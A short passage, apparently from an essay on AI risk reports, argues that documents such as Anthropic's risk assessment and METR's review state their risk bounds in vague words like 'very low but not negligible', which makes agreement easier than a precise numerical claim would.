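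None of these documents attempts a conditional proof. They give their verdicts in words, so their bounds on risk are vague. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, so the phrase doesn't settle whether the risk is below 1 in 100,000. This vagueness makes agreement easier. METR could find several of Anthropic's sub-claims weak and still accept "very low but not negligible", because the phrase covers a wide range of risks. If Anthropic had claimed a risk below 1 in 100,000, even a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in its argument could have undermined the claim, and METR would have found the weak sub-claims very hard to overlook.
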